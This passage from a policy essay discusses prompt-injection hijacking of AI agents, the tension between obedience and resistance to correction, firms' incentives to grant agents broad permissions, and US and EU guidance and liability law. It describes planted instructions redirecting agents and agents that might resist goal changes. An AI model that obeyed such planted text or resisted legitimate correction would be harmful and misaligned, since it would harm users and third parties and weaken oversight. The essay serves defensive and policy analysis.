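The difference would matter to anyone trying to stop the agents. A thief can be arrested, or may take the money and leave, but an abandoned agent leaves nobody to arrest and nobody to call it off. Official categories don't capture this very well. According to Aguardic, a vendor that follows US standards work, CAISI has asked for comments on agent hijacking and, separately, on uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates attacks on agents that companies deploy for good purposes from criminals' use of their own agents. Both distinctions help decide which team should handle a problem, but a hijacked agent whose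 attacker has vanished would start in CAISI's first category and end up behaving much like the models in the second.

### Obedience and resistance

An agent that does whatever it is told is easy to hijack, but one that resists changes to its goals may be hard for its owner to correct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine a version of this conflict in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as future AI that surpasses people in virtually all intellectual work. An AGI with the wrong goals may take power for itself, but one that reliably does what people want gives enormous power to those who control it, and they may abuse it. They think the same trade-off might exist in current systems, with less at stake.

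Their main worry is that the methods that make a model helpful and predictable also make it useful to the wrong people. Safety researchers often aim for corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system's goals after building it. But anyone who gains that ability can also repurpose the system. Commercial pressure also favors compliant systems, because few customers want an assistant that refuses their requests.

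An agent that resists all changes to its goals is also dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system whose goals were badly chosen at the start. The same would be true of planted goals, because an assistant that protected its memory against any change would also protect an instruction that a stranger had slipped in the week before.

A natural reply is that an agent should obey only the right people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "alignment target" for the group whose goals a system is supposed to follow, and show that the trade-off is not logically necessary, because it depends partly on who is in that group. They concentrate on misuse by designers and users, and treat outsiders who steal a model's weights much like designers. An attacker who plants text in an email has no account with the service and never touches the weights,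 so they have power over the agent only if it mistakes them for someone in the target group.

Suppose an agent estimates how likely it is that an instruction came from its owner, and obeys if the estimate is above some threshold. With a higher threshold, it ignores more attackers but also more of its owner's requests. If its estimates are no better than guesses, the only option is to adjust the threshold, and any gain in security makes the agent less obedient to its owner. If the estimates improve, the agent can obey its owner more often and attackers less often.

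Supervised fine-tuning against injections made Llama-3.1-8B much worse at its job, but PIPETTE protected Qwen3-4B without any such loss. The trade-off between resisting injections and doing the job well therefore seems to come largely from models' difficulty in telling who is speaking, which developers can reduce.

Tarsney mentions an argument by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that agents built on language models are easier to align reliably than agents trained by reinforcement learning. A user can give such an agent its objective in ordinary language. This is an advantage, but hijackers also exploit it, since anyone can write ordinary language.

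An agent that obeys only its owner can still do harm. The owner may be malicious, an attacker may have taken over the owner's account, or the owner may have told the agent to follow instructions in a stranger's document.

People can correct an agent without its cooperation, however. An owner can cancel its access keys, stop the program or delete its memory, and a developer can retrain the model. None of these steps requires the agent to accept a message that claims to come from its developer, which an attacker could forge. An agent could therefore reject every instruction from outsiders and still be easy to switch off. The conflict between resisting hijacking and accepting correction is sharper when people correct an agent by talking to it, as most users do, because the agent then has to judge whether to trust the text it receives.

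### Why firms grant broad permissions anyway

Developers have known about prompt injection since 2022, and many still sell agents that can read private mail, browse the web and send messages. Convenience explains much of this. An assistant that sends replies saves more time than one that leaves them as drafts, and every request for approval reduces the time saved. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that companies have an incentive to make AI as useful as possible to paying users, even if this weakens protection against misuse.

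Competition adds to the pressure. Carlsmith describes how a firm that would have spent longer on safety may accept more risk to avoid falling behind its rivals, which gives them a reason to do the same. A few careless firms can also cause trouble on their own. If 20 firms sell agents and each has an independent 90% chance of setting cautious permissions, the chance that all of them do is only 12%.

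Other people also bear much of the cost. As an invented example, suppose that broad permissions earn a firm an extra $20 per customer each year and cause an average of $30 in losses from hijacking. The firm bears only $5 of those losses. The rest falls on customers, on contacts who receive fraudulent messages, and on people whose details were in somebody else's mailbox. The firm makes $15 per customer by granting the permissions, although everyone together is $10 worse off. A firm can therefore grant too much access without being reckless or even mistaken about the risk. Carlsmith compares this kind of problem to carbon emissions, which mostly harm people other than the emitter.

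He also offers the drug industry as a reason not to be too gloomy. Companies there compete fiercely to be first to market, but there has been no race to the bottom on safety. He thinks this may be because market forces, regulation and legal liability have kept minimum standards high enough. If so, the permissions that firms give their agents will depend partly on which harms the law makes them pay for.

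### What guidance and law ask of firms

The US cybersecurity agency CISA already advises firms to sandbox an agent's tools, give each call the least privilege it needs, and filter inputs and outputs (*CISA: Secure agentic AI adoption guide released*). OWASP's list of risks for agents, summarised by Lumenova AI (2026), includes agents that use inherited or stored credentials to act far beyond their intended scope. It also names prompt injection, misalignment and unsafe delegation as causes of a single vulnerability, the misuse of legitimate tools. Grouping these causes together is reasonable when a firm sets permissions, because a spending limit works equally well whatever made the agent overspend.

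NIST has so far mostly requested comments, which doesn't oblige firms to do anything. Aguardic reports that one request, with a deadline in March 2026, covered which defences work and how to constrain and monitor agents in use. Another, due in April, was about extending existing identity and authorisation standards to agents. Better standards of this kind could help agents obey the right people, because software could check who had authorised an action without relying on the model's judgement.

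The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is an assessment and doesn't impose duties either. It describes prompt injection as particularly difficult to defend against because the attack arrives in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls. That would be a poor excuse for a firm, since it controls what the agent can do after reading that content. Outsiders may struggle to check how well a firm exercises that control because, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the assessment also found that companies' economic incentives hinder transparency.

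Binding law covers only part of the problem. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit their weaknesses and alter their use or outputs, which comes close to describing hijacking. But the high-risk category is for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an ordinary email assistant would probably fall outside it.

The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product harms someone, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by arguing that an outsider helped to cause the harm, for instance by exploiting a security flaw. This could matter a great deal for hijacking, which always involves an outsider. The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. Someone might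 therefore have a claim under it if their hijacked assistant deleted their family photographs, but would have to rely on other laws or on their bank if it sent their savings to a thief.
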